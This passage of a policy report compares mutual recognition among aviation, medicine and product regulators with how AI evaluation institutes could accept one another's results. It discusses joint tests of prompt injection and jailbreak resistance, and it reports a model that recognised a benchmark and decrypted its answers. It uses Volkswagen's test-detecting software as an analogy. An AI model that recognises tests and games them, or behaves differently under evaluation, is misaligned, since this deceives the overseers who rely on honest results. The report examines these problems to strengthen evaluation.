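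Under any recognition agreement, the second authority can miss a danger if it decides what to examine from a description supplied by the first authority and the manufacturer. The FAA could not warn EASA about a danger it had not understood itself. AI institutes would have the same problem if they relied on a developer's list of what was new in a model to decide which tests to repeat.

Better information might not have been enough, though, because a partial review can evidently miss faults even in the subjects it covers. EASA had also chosen to look at the wiring rules and at how pilots deal with unreliable airspeed readings. It later found that some of the wiring to the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, broke the rules on physical separation, so damage to one bundle could have moved the stabiliser without a command. It also found that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave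 pilots too much to do at once.

EASA spent more than 20 months on a new review before letting the 737 MAX return to service in January 2021. It worked with the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities but drew its own conclusions. Its staff checked the redesigned MCAS, searched the rest of the flight controls for similar weaknesses, and audited both Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer. Its pilots flew failure scenarios in a simulator, and some results differed from those in Boeing's documents.

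EASA required new software, rewiring, revised procedures and practical training for pilots. It also prohibited some high-precision navigation procedures because its simulator tests had not fully shown that the aircraft could cope with sensor failures during those procedures. It concluded that the problems with Boeing's methods were not confined to MCAS. Even this review was not completely independent, because the pandemic limited EASA's access to Boeing's simulator and EASA relied partly on the other authorities' tests for one type of failure.

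### Closer scrutiny and its critics

In September 2019 Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, said the 737 MAX crashes could lead to a "very strong change" in the relationship between EASA and the FAA, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019). In January 2021 members of the European Parliament questioned him about EASA's independence from the FAA, as Aviation Today (2021) reported. Ky told them that EASA would review American projects more independently and make its own safety assessments.

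This alarmed two Republican congressmen, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, who asked the US transportation secretary to confirm that EASA's plans did not violate the aviation agreement. AIN's *Dickson* describes the reply from Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA. He accepted that an authority may always examine another's work more closely, but said there was a limit to what it could reasonably insist on under such an agreement. EASA had critics on both sides of the Atlantic, some saying it trusted the FAA too much and others too little.

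EASA used later versions of the aircraft to follow up its findings. Boeing agreed to develop a more reliable angle-of-attack system for the larger MAX 10 and then fit it to aircraft already in service. Boeing also had to improve its safety analyses, which EASA would verify when it validated the MAX 10. American lawmakers meanwhile imposed stricter requirements, which considerably delayed the smaller MAX 7. The FAA certified that version only in August 2026, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). The MAX 10 followed on 20 October. *updt • La FAA certifie le Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Lapers, 2026) reports that it has an improved angle-of-attack system, probably the one Boeing promised EASA, and that the system will become standard across the MAX family.

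By then EASA and the FAA were on better terms. In March 2026 EASA's current director, Florian Guillermet, told Hepher and Plucinska of Reuters that the agencies were working as "trustful partners". He said he had no indication that the FAA was neglecting its duties or that Boeing was failing to respond properly. The FAA has also regained some confidence in Boeing. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in July, after an eight-month safety review, the FAA again allowed the company to issue airworthiness certificates for newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

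Guillermet's statement is encouraging, but the head of one agency has diplomatic reasons to speak well of another. The agencies have to record the hours EASA spends validating American designs, and the current figures would be better evidence of how far EASA has gone back to relying on the FAA.

### The 1998 agreement between the US and the EU

In aviation, two agencies that already relied on each other lost some of their trust. The EU and the United States had a different problem with their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), a trade agreement they signed after four years of negotiations. It has separate annexes for six sectors, and each annex started with a trial period in which the regulators were supposed to gain confidence in each other. Correia de Brito and colleagues traced what happened next.

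| Sector | Planned trial period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | 2 years | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | 2 years | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 until 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 2 years | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | 3 years, later extended by 2 | Defunct in 2003 |
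| Inspections of medicine factories | 3 years | Never fully implemented in its original form |

The two annexes that lasted covered only about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had hoped to help. They were the easiest to carry out, because makers of telecommunications equipment increasingly followed international standards and both sides were willing to use private certifiers. But the EU soon let manufacturers declare conformity themselves for the products in both annexes, so American exporters needed recognised certifiers less. Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that recognition is easiest in lightly regulated markets, where it is also least needed.

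The annex on boats worked at first but attracted little interest, because American exporters preferred to keep using the European certifiers they already knew. It covered only safety, so when the EU added requirements on noise and emissions, the annex no longer matched European law and stopped operating.

In electrical safety, the dispute was over who should check the certifiers. The annex required OSHA to rely on European authorities for on-site reviews of European laboratories. OSHA complained that the EU had passed on applications from 15 countries with little review, and that most of the applications were not in English. It insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, began charging for the visits in October 2000, and rejected several applications. The European Commission thought this violated the agreement. A cooperative joint committee could probably have dealt with missing translations,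 but there are signs that the two sides did not cooperate much.

The United States also had less reason than the EU to persist. The EU accepted manufacturers' own declarations, so the annex would mainly have helped European exporters. American manufacturers opposed it because OSHA's requirements gave them some protection from foreign competitors.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for the other two annexes that failed. According to the FDA's rule in the Federal Register (1998), the medicines annex covered reports on factory inspections, and the devices annex covered inspections of manufacturers' quality systems and some product evaluations. The FDA believed it had to study each European country's laws, institutions and practices as well as the EU's directives. It also wanted joint training and joint inspections before recognising anyone. An FDA official said the agency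 had not received enough money for this extra work and would not compromise on health for the sake of the trade balance. The regulators never completed the confidence-building activities they had agreed on.

Consumer groups shared some of the FDA's concerns. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, an alliance of American and European consumer organisations, objected that the devices annex would hand a regulator's duties to private bodies in another country. It argued that looser oversight would help industry evade regulation.

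These were serious concerns, but they did not make failure inevitable. Canada managed to evaluate the medicine inspectors of the same 15 EU countries during a shorter trial period. The FDA probably lacked resources and motivation as well as evidence. Trade officials had negotiated the agreement with strong support from the heads of large companies, who wanted a single test accepted everywhere. The officials had also combined unrelated sectors so that each side would gain something. The regulators, who would get the blame if a foreign inspector missed a danger, had less reason to care whether the package was balanced.

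In 2004 the Commission decided to seek no more agreements of this type with the United States, after concluding that a political agreement could not guarantee results where an independent agency had to carry it out. The two sides did agree on marine equipment that year, but both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization, so a product approved on one side could go on sale on the other without further tests. Electrical goods remained unresolved, and Orgalim (2023), which represents European manufacturers, was still asking for talks on machinery and electrical equipment 25 years after the original agreement.

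### How medicine inspections eventually succeeded

Authorities inspect medicine factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, which includes standards for cleanliness, equipment and records. Before mutual recognition, French and FDA inspectors were both likely to visit a French factory that exported to the United States and check much the same things.

The EU and the FDA revised the failed annex in 2017, after years of pilot projects on inspections. The EU confirmed in June that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to its own. The FDA recognised the European authorities in stages, starting on 1 November with those of Austria, France, Italy and several other countries. Germany had to wait until June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, until 11 July, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Recognition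 was then complete, 21 years after the original agreement. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the FDA had taken five years to assess all 28 member states.

Political pressure may have helped near the end. In July 2018, US President Trump and European Commission President Juncker had promised to reduce trade barriers in sectors including pharmaceuticals, according to WiredGov's *EU-U.S. trade talks* (2019). The FDA also had a deadline of 15 July 2019 to assess every member state. Missing it could have ended the agreement, although the parties could extend the date, according to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*. The FDA finished four days early.

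Recognition has since reduced duplicate inspections and tests. European authorities no longer repeat the FDA's inspections of American factories, and the FDA is expected not to repeat theirs. European importers can also stop retesting human medicines made in the United States if the manufacturer has done the tests there and certified the batch. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on some FDA inspections in other countries, after assessing each case.

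The agreement is still fairly narrow. It covers inspections, so each side still decides for itself whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. It does not yet apply to human vaccines or medicines made from human plasma. In exceptional cases, either side may still inspect any factory on the other's territory. When the two sides extended recognition to veterinary medicines, the FDA assessed the European authorities again. Sixteen countries qualified in May 2023, and the FDA completed the rest of its assessments three years later.

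### When politics intervenes

Recognition of medical devices between Switzerland and the EU lapsed on 26 May 2021, even though Switzerland had much better conditions for recognition than the United States did in 1998. Switzerland's technical laws were so close to the EU's, and it shared so many European standards, that Correia de Brito and colleagues described it in 2016 as deeply integrated into the EU's market for goods.

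A new EU regulation on medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021, but the EU had declined to update its mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland to match. The EU had made the update depend on progress towards a broader treaty on Switzerland's access to the EU market, and the Swiss government abandoned negotiations on that treaty the same day. The dispute was not about whether Swiss devices were safe or Swiss certifiers competent. Without the update, Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU and change their labels, and Switzerland introduced similar requirements for devices from the EU.

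Aviation has faced this kind of pressure too. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to withdraw American certification from Canadian business jets and impose extra tariffs unless Canada approved several American models. Guillermet would not comment directly on the dispute, but told Hepher and Plucinska that certification was a technical job and had to remain one. If a government uses certification as leverage, other countries can no longer assume that its decisions reflect its engineers' findings.

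Politics can also start a negotiation. In August 2025, the EU and the United States committed to negotiating mutual recognition in cybersecurity as part of a wider trade framework. There was little sign of progress by the following June, when DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) was still calling on the two sides to launch a work programme. DIGITALEUROPE is a technology trade association whose members would save money if they could avoid duplicate tests.

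Under the trade association's modest proposal, each side would first accept test results from the other's competent bodies for a few kinds of product, using the surviving part of the 1998 agreement and the EU's existing rules for radio equipment. Officials would compare the two sides' requirements and test methods where international standards leave gaps. The association also wants safeguards to stop wider disputes over digital policy from delaying the technical work. These suggestions avoid some of the mistakes of 1998, but a trade association can't make the regulators trust one another.

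### What the working agreements had in common

In the most successful cases, regulators did much of the checking before anyone relied on the result. The FDA's five years of assessments must have begun around 2014, about three years before the revised annex took effect. In 1998, governments announced a package first and expected their regulators to become confident on a schedule. A deadline seems to have helped the FDA finish work that was well under way, but similar pressure in 1998 did little for work the agencies had barely started.

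Shared rules made recognition easier for marine and telecommunications equipment, but they were not essential for medicines, where the FDA and the European authorities needed only to find each other's inspections equivalent. Recognition can also extend beyond simple measurements to work that requires judgement, such as factory inspections. Common Criteria members cut back recognition of this kind of work in 2014, but the FDA and the European authorities accept each other's inspections after assessing how the other side works.

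The medicine and aviation agreements both let the receiving authority re-examine what its partner has already assessed. This probably helped the aviation agreement survive the 737 MAX crashes, because EASA could examine American designs more closely without abandoning recognition. If EASA could only have accepted or rejected the FAA's certificates, it might have had to reject them.

Agreements also need a reliable way to keep up with rule changes. Recognition of boats and of Swiss medical devices ended after the EU revised its requirements and the agreements were not updated to match. In the Swiss case, the need for an update also gave the EU a chance to apply political pressure. An AI agreement that named particular tests would need frequent updates. Unless technical bodies could make those updates themselves, any government could delay the updates to seek a concession on something else.

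## Do different AI evaluators get the same result from the same model?

In proficiency testing, laboratories all measure the same item. The closest AI equivalent is a series of joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are AI institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

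The Network has published three exercises, the last from July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise, but Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller comparison of their own in 2026.

### Three institutes test Llama 3.1

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The model is now far behind the frontier, but the exercise is still useful because the institutes explained why their scores differed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called the exercise a proof of concept and accepted that the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

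One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems with a single correct answer, so its results should be about as easy to reproduce as any in AI. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the British test and 96.4% in the American test.

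The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The first score had partly reflected Singapore's software, but a government that received only that score would have had little reason to doubt it.

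The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. They reported F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong and missing content in an answer.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Four worked examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions tuned to the benchmark | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

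### What the stated ranges leave out

The E_n number that laboratories use, with its limit of 1, can show whether these ranges explain the gap between the American and British scores. If the ranges are expanded uncertainties, the result is:

E_n = (82.7 − 73.3) / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 9.4 / 0.5 = 18.8

The Network's account doesn't define the ranges, but they are probably standard errors. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the standard error for a score of 94.8% is √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319), or 0.6 percentage points. The British reported the same range for GSM8K, and the formula reproduces the American range too. If the ranges are standard errors, each must be doubled before the calculation, which halves the result to 9.4.

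An E_n of 9.4 would be a very poor result for two laboratories measuring leakage current. The British and American scores on GSM8K, however, give an E_n of about 1.0, which is borderline.

The standard error estimates how much a score would change if the institute drew a different set of similar questions. It leaves out the effect of the prompt, the length limit and the answer-reading software, because the institute kept these fixed. Adding more questions would narrow the stated range but would not bring the British and American scores closer together.

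An accredited laboratory must also estimate the uncertainty from its method. A crude way to do this for SQuAD 2.0 is to treat the three prompts as a sample of those a competent evaluator might write. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated errors. With an expanded uncertainty of 9.4 points each, the British and American results would agree comfortably (E_n = 0.7), but neither would be much use to a regulator whose threshold was 80. The Network similarly suggested reporting the range of scores that different prompting strategies produce.

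Both scores are correct, because the British tested the model with simple instructions and the Americans tested it after somebody had worked on the prompt. A government would need to know which kind of score it was getting.

### When the graders disagree

Many AI tests have no answer key, so a person or another model has to judge each response. The Network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well such judging works across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, requests in ten languages involving crime, privacy, copyright and attempted jailbreaks. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and members then checked its judgements in languages they knew.

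Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The judge model disagreed with them on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Its mistakes often went in one direction. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, people found 81 unacceptable. The judge model flagged only 41 of those, and it flagged none that people had accepted. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. In a typical mistake, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

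Human annotators also disagreed with one another. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. The February summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), acknowledges that some subjectivity remained despite detailed guides and long discussion.

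Some disagreements had a legal basis. The Canadian team pointed out that a request involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired. The same response could therefore be acceptable in one country and a copyright violation in another.

Judging became harder in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one half of the exercise, led by Singapore, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were fraudulent, some hid malicious instructions in a file or web page, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. Depending on the language, one agent behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks and the other in 14% to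 35%. One judge model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and another on 23% to 41%.

The meaning of a pass was also unclear. The agents seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team suspected that they were just worse at carrying them out. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved. A foreign government that saw only the pass rate could easily conclude that the agents were safe when they were only less capable.

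### Tokens, tools and attempts

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and other effort an evaluator uses to get a model to show what it can do. The other half of the July 2025 exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured how much several parts of elicitation affected the results. British, Australian and EU evaluators ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They started with the same settings: ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Each then changed different settings.

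Most of the changes made little difference:

- Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes.
- Two alternative prompts had no significant effect overall.
- Removing one of the main tools had no significant effect either, because the models found ways round it, such as running Python from the command line. They used far more tokens in doing so.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one of the two models. The report's analysis and its list of key findings disagree about which one.

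Elicitation can still affect results. These models succeeded in only about a tenth of their attempts at Cybench, and they often wasted a larger budget by repeating themselves. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that too low a budget limit could make a more capable model look weaker than it is. On SQuAD 2.0, differences in prompting changed the score by more than nine points.

Faults in the test also lowered scores. One Intercode task gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or blocked internet access, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but an institute that repaired the test would probably get a higher score from the same model.

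The scoring rule can matter even more than the settings. On about half of the Intercode tasks, the models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If a model solves a task in 30% of its attempts, its average score is 30%, but its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Two institutes could therefore report 30% and 97% from identical logs. The average is more useful to a company that wants a reliable assistant, while the 97% is more relevant to a hacker who can keep trying.

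### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

Some participants in the Network's exercises didn't run the models. The institutes in charge did much of the measuring, and the others often translated prompts or marked the results. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. An institute that only marks transcripts can catch a bad judgement, but it can't run the test itself and discover a fault like Singapore's in 2024 by getting a different score.

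The comparison between Singapore and South Korea comes closer to the laboratory method. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine tasks that could expose confidential data. In one, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send round a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing that its employer is considering legal action against that company.

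The two institutes agreed on the tasks, the scoring criteria and the judge model, but each built its own software. Each then ran three agents ten times on every task. The table shows how often the agents met every criterion on the six tasks that Singapore designed.

| Agent | Fully correct: Singapore's runs | Fully correct: South Korea's runs | Fully safe: Singapore's runs | Fully safe: South Korea's runs |
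|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Model C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Model B performed best in Singapore's runs and worst in South Korea's. If we treat the runs as independent, E_n is about 1.3 for Model B's two correctness scores, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. E_n is 0.2 for Model A and 0.4 for Model C, so their scores agree within the wide uncertainty of 60 runs.

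The institutes agreed much more closely about safety. Both found that Model B almost never mishandled data on these tasks and that the other two models mishandled it in roughly half their runs. A government asking which agent was safest with confidential information would have got the same answer from either institute.

However, similar safety scores can rest on different amounts of evidence. The institutes left out any safety criterion that an agent's actions never tested. For example, an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it. For Model A, this removed 2% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 13% in South Korea's.

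This time, the judge model agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of the criteria in a sample of Singapore's runs and 95.6% in a sample of South Korea's. The institutes had replaced broad questions about whether an agent leaked sensitive information with narrow factual ones, such as whether an email contained a password-like access key. The improvement since 2025 may be smaller than it looks, because the 2025 figures count whole tasks and come from different models. Both institutes used the same judge and criteria, so most of their disagreement about Model B's competence probably arose while the agent was working rather than during grading.

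The two setups differed in several ways that could explain their different results. South Korea connected its agents to some live services where Singapore used imitations. The institutes also set different limits on run length and gave agents different ways to ask a simulated user questions. They kept these differences to see whether they affected the findings, but the comparison doesn't show which ones did.

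### What the Network has agreed

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles that members agreed on when they met in San Diego in December 2025. Several address problems in the joint tests. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, decide whether they want to measure a model's best or typical performance, and check for significant faults, for instance by reading transcripts. They should also report each evaluation separately, state the uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures. The other two principles are to set a clear objective and to make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

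NIST (2026), the parent body of the American institute, called this consensus "preliminary". Members had not settled how flexible a report template should be, or how much evaluators should reveal about tests of dangerous abilities. Both questions affect mutual recognition, because a foreign government can't check a result if the report omits the test settings.

The Network completed its first best practice document in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it should make evaluations more comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests in which software or another model grades the answers, mainly tests of capability that already exist. It gives fairly specific advice:

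- Evaluators should always score outputs in the same way. They may adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to know the most it can do.
- They should tune prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, the document suggests 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Otherwise a high score may only show that the evaluator fitted the prompt to the questions.
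- They should record the company hosting the model, because different hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.
- They should keep full logs, check judge models against people, and investigate large differences from the developer's published scores.

This advice would probably have prevented or exposed much of the trouble in the 2024 pilot. It is only guidance, though, and lacks the peer assessment that supports recognition between laboratories. It also leaves out a great deal:

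- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards
- agents, although the document says that many of its practices apply to them
- propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task
- assessments that need experts in a field, and tests in open-ended real-world settings
- how to build a new evaluation, and how to interpret the results of any evaluation.

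The document probably does not cover most of the British tests of Claude Mythos 5, because they dealt with safeguards, alignment, monitoring and cyber tasks that usually require agents. The Network plans to focus on agents next.

### Which results another government could use now

Automated tests with fixed questions and checkable answers are ready for limited recognition. One government could accept another's score as data if it also received the exact model version, settings, code and logs. It could rerun a small sample to look for faults like the one in Singapore's software. Even then, it should not base a decision on a difference of one or two points, and it would still have to decide for itself what the score implied.

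In tests of what a model can do at its best, success is stronger evidence than failure. If one institute gets a model to break into a well-defended network, others can be fairly confident that the model has the ability, provided the logs show that it didn't cheat or already know the answer. If the model fails, it might still have succeeded with a better prompt or a larger budget. Governments could therefore accept one another's findings that a model is dangerous well before they accept findings that it is not.

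Where grading depends on judgement, it is better to share the transcript than the verdict. The transcript is the nearest equivalent to the raw reading of 0.4 milliamperes, which two countries can compare with different limits. Canada could take Singapore's transcripts, drop the question about Eliot and mark the rest under Canadian law. It would still have to pay for the marking, but not for running the model.

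Results for agents are not yet comparable enough to recognise in general. The 2026 comparison suggests that a very large difference, such as Model B's lead on safety, may hold when the evaluator changes, but it covered only three models and 12 tasks. The joint exercises provide no evidence that different evaluators would get the same results from red-teaming or human uplift studies. The second exercise included jailbreaks, but only as a fixed list of prompts, which gives little evidence of whether two teams of skilled attackers would find the same weaknesses.

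Governments therefore have the least need to share the tests that are easiest to recognise, because rerunning a fixed list of questions costs little. The expensive tests depend on skilled people searching for something they may not find. To compare those people, an organiser could train a hidden ability or flaw into an open model and send the model to every institute. Like the institute that built the sealed box in the leakage comparison, the organiser would know the right answer in advance and could see who found it. A planted flaw might be easier or harder to find than a natural one, but the results would give governments some evidence about which institutes to trust when they report finding no danger.

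## Does a test result stay valid when the model changes or recognises the test?

Developers keep changing AI models after release, so two institutes could get identical scores from a model in March and both scores could be out of date by May. A result can also be misleading from the start if the model behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Product regulators have long experience with the first problem and have dealt with the second at least in the Volkswagen case.

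### When a certified product changes

If the Japanese company fixes a bug in its certified firewall, the Common Criteria certificate does not automatically cover the new version. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the CCRA's development board (CCDB), sets out the minimum procedure for getting other members to recognise the changed product.

The company first writes an impact analysis report, which lists the changes and identifies which of the documents and tests behind the certificate they affect. The certification body that handled the original evaluation then decides whether the changes are minor or major. If they are minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's public listing, usually without new work by the laboratory. If they are major, the laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply, and the certification body issues a new certificate.

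A separate procedure, re-assessment, covers products that have stayed the same while attackers have improved. The original laboratory repeats its search for vulnerabilities using newer attacks. If the firewall no longer resists an attacker of the strength originally claimed, the company must either publish the level the firewall did reach or have its certificate archived. However, the company normally has to request re-assessment, and it has little reason to do so if it expects a worse result.

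CCDB says there is "no fixed method" for telling minor changes from major ones. An edit to one small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on security, while a widespread edit may have none. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, therefore tells developers to check the total change since the first certified version as well as the latest change.

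Aviation rules make the same distinction between minor and major changes. A minor change has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects its airworthiness. Every other change is major. In Europe, an approved design organisation can approve many minor changes itself. For a major change, the manufacturer has to show that the altered parts, and whatever they affect, meet the rules, though older rules can often still apply to the rest of the aircraft. If the change is extensive enough, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

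Both procedures depend on someone noticing everything a change affects. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a change to the existing 737 design without fully understanding MCAS.

### What can change after an AI test

An AI model has more ways to change than a firewall does. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use a system built around a model, which may include tools, filters, memory and a store of documents. A test result can go out of date for any of these reasons:

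- The developer trains the model further and so changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training for one purpose can alter behaviour elsewhere.
- The developer or a customer rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation.
- The model gets new tools, such as web search or the ability to run code.
- The developer strengthens, weakens or replaces the safeguards.
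- Users pay for more computation, which allows longer reasoning or more attempts at a task.
- Somebody finds a better way to elicit what the model can do.

Better elicitation can change a model's test result even when the model has not changed, just as a new attack can change the result for an old firewall. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025, acknowledges that the institute's methods were far from reaching the most that a well-motivated user could get out of a model. A capability score is therefore a minimum, and it can rise without the developer releasing anything.

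Behaviour can also shift while a model keeps the same name. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT, for example by deceiving users about the tools they had used. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. The largest shifts, however, came with new models.

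### Tested in March, changed in May

Suppose an institute tests a model in March, both with and without its safeguards. In May the developer trains the model further to improve its coding, adds web search, replaces the safety filter and doubles the reasoning limit. A second government then asks which of the March results it can still use.

| March result | Use in May | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 62% on 600 chemistry questions | Run the questions again, which is cheap | The weights are different, and web search may supply answers |
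| Broke into a test network | Assume that it still can | The changes are more likely to add to this ability than to remove it |
| Failed to break into a better-defended network | Discard | Coding practice, web search or longer reasoning could each be enough to succeed |
| Resisted 40 hours of expert jailbreaking | Repeat | The filter is new |
| Handled confidential data safely in 95% of tasks | Repeat | The weights and tools are different |
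| The institute's tasks, grading rules and record of competence | Keep | They do not depend on this model |

Very little of the earlier testing still applies except the unfavourable findings and the institute's methods. But if the developer had replaced only the filter, every result from the version without safeguards would still be valid, and the institute would mainly have to repeat the jailbreaking tests. Common Criteria certifiers similarly treat a change outside the evaluated part of a product as minor, as long as the interface stays the same. Institutes that test a model and its safeguards separately can therefore reuse more of their work.

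New weights are the hardest change to classify. The firewall company can trace an edit through its design documents, but an AI developer cannot tell which behaviours have changed by comparing the old and new weights. An institute could instead rerun a small fixed set of tasks and order a full test if the results change. Singapore AISI recommends keeping such sets and deciding in advance what should trigger a new assessment.

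UK AISI's early plan was similar. It would start with a few days of automated tests, follow with one or two weeks of closer work if they found something worrying, and then add several weeks of expert testing if necessary. The institute left open how well the quick tests could substitute for the slow ones. Until evaluators know that, a government that accepts a foreign finding that a change was "minor" will be relying on a guess.

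The timetable would also have to be much shorter than for security products. The CCRA generally lets a company add minor changes to a certificate for up to two years. Claude Mythos 5.1 came 84 days after Mythos 5, and at that pace two years would cover eight further models.

### Shared methods and secret questions

Standards bodies publish their product tests, and this does little harm. A manufacturer who designs a coffee machine to meet the published limit for leakage current makes a safer machine. But an AI test loses its value once its questions and answers get into a model's training data.

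Test answers can also leak. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and its answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers, so encrypting answers that are left online is evidently not enough to keep a model from reading them.

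Secrecy protects a test but makes it harder for another government to trust the result. In the Network's joint exercises, evaluators found faults such as a wrong file name because they could read one another's tasks and transcripts. An outsider who sees only a score from a secret test cannot find such faults. If the institute shares the questions with nine partners, they can check them, but the questions could then leak from nine more places.

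Proficiency testing suggests a compromise, since its organisers already send laboratories items without revealing the reference value. An organiser that all the institutes trust could publish a specification with the topics, difficulty, grading rules and 100 sample questions. It could then write 900 more questions to the same specification and keep them sealed on isolated machines, where visiting assessors could read but not copy them. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers could record the questions when they reach the model. The institute would need either a copy of the model on its own hardware or a verifiable promise that the developer won't record the questions.

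Rotation would limit the damage from leaks. The organiser could retire a third of the questions every few months and publish them, so that anyone could check their quality. This would also provide a test for contamination. Suppose a new model scores 84% on 500 retired questions and 71% on 500 sealed ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 500 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 500) = 0.026, or 2.6 points,

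so a gap of 13 points is very unlikely to be chance. The retired questions might just be easier. But if an older model, trained before their publication, scores 70% on both sets, the new model has probably learned from the published answers.

The main drawback is the cost of having experts keep writing questions. The method also suits short questions better than long agent tasks, which take much more work to build. Governments that classify their tests might be unwilling to share even the specification.

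### Volkswagen's emissions software

Secret questions do not help if the model can tell it is being tested. Car regulators discovered this problem with Volkswagen. They used to measure exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

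The US Environmental Protection Agency exposed the software in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it. Researchers had found the first evidence by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

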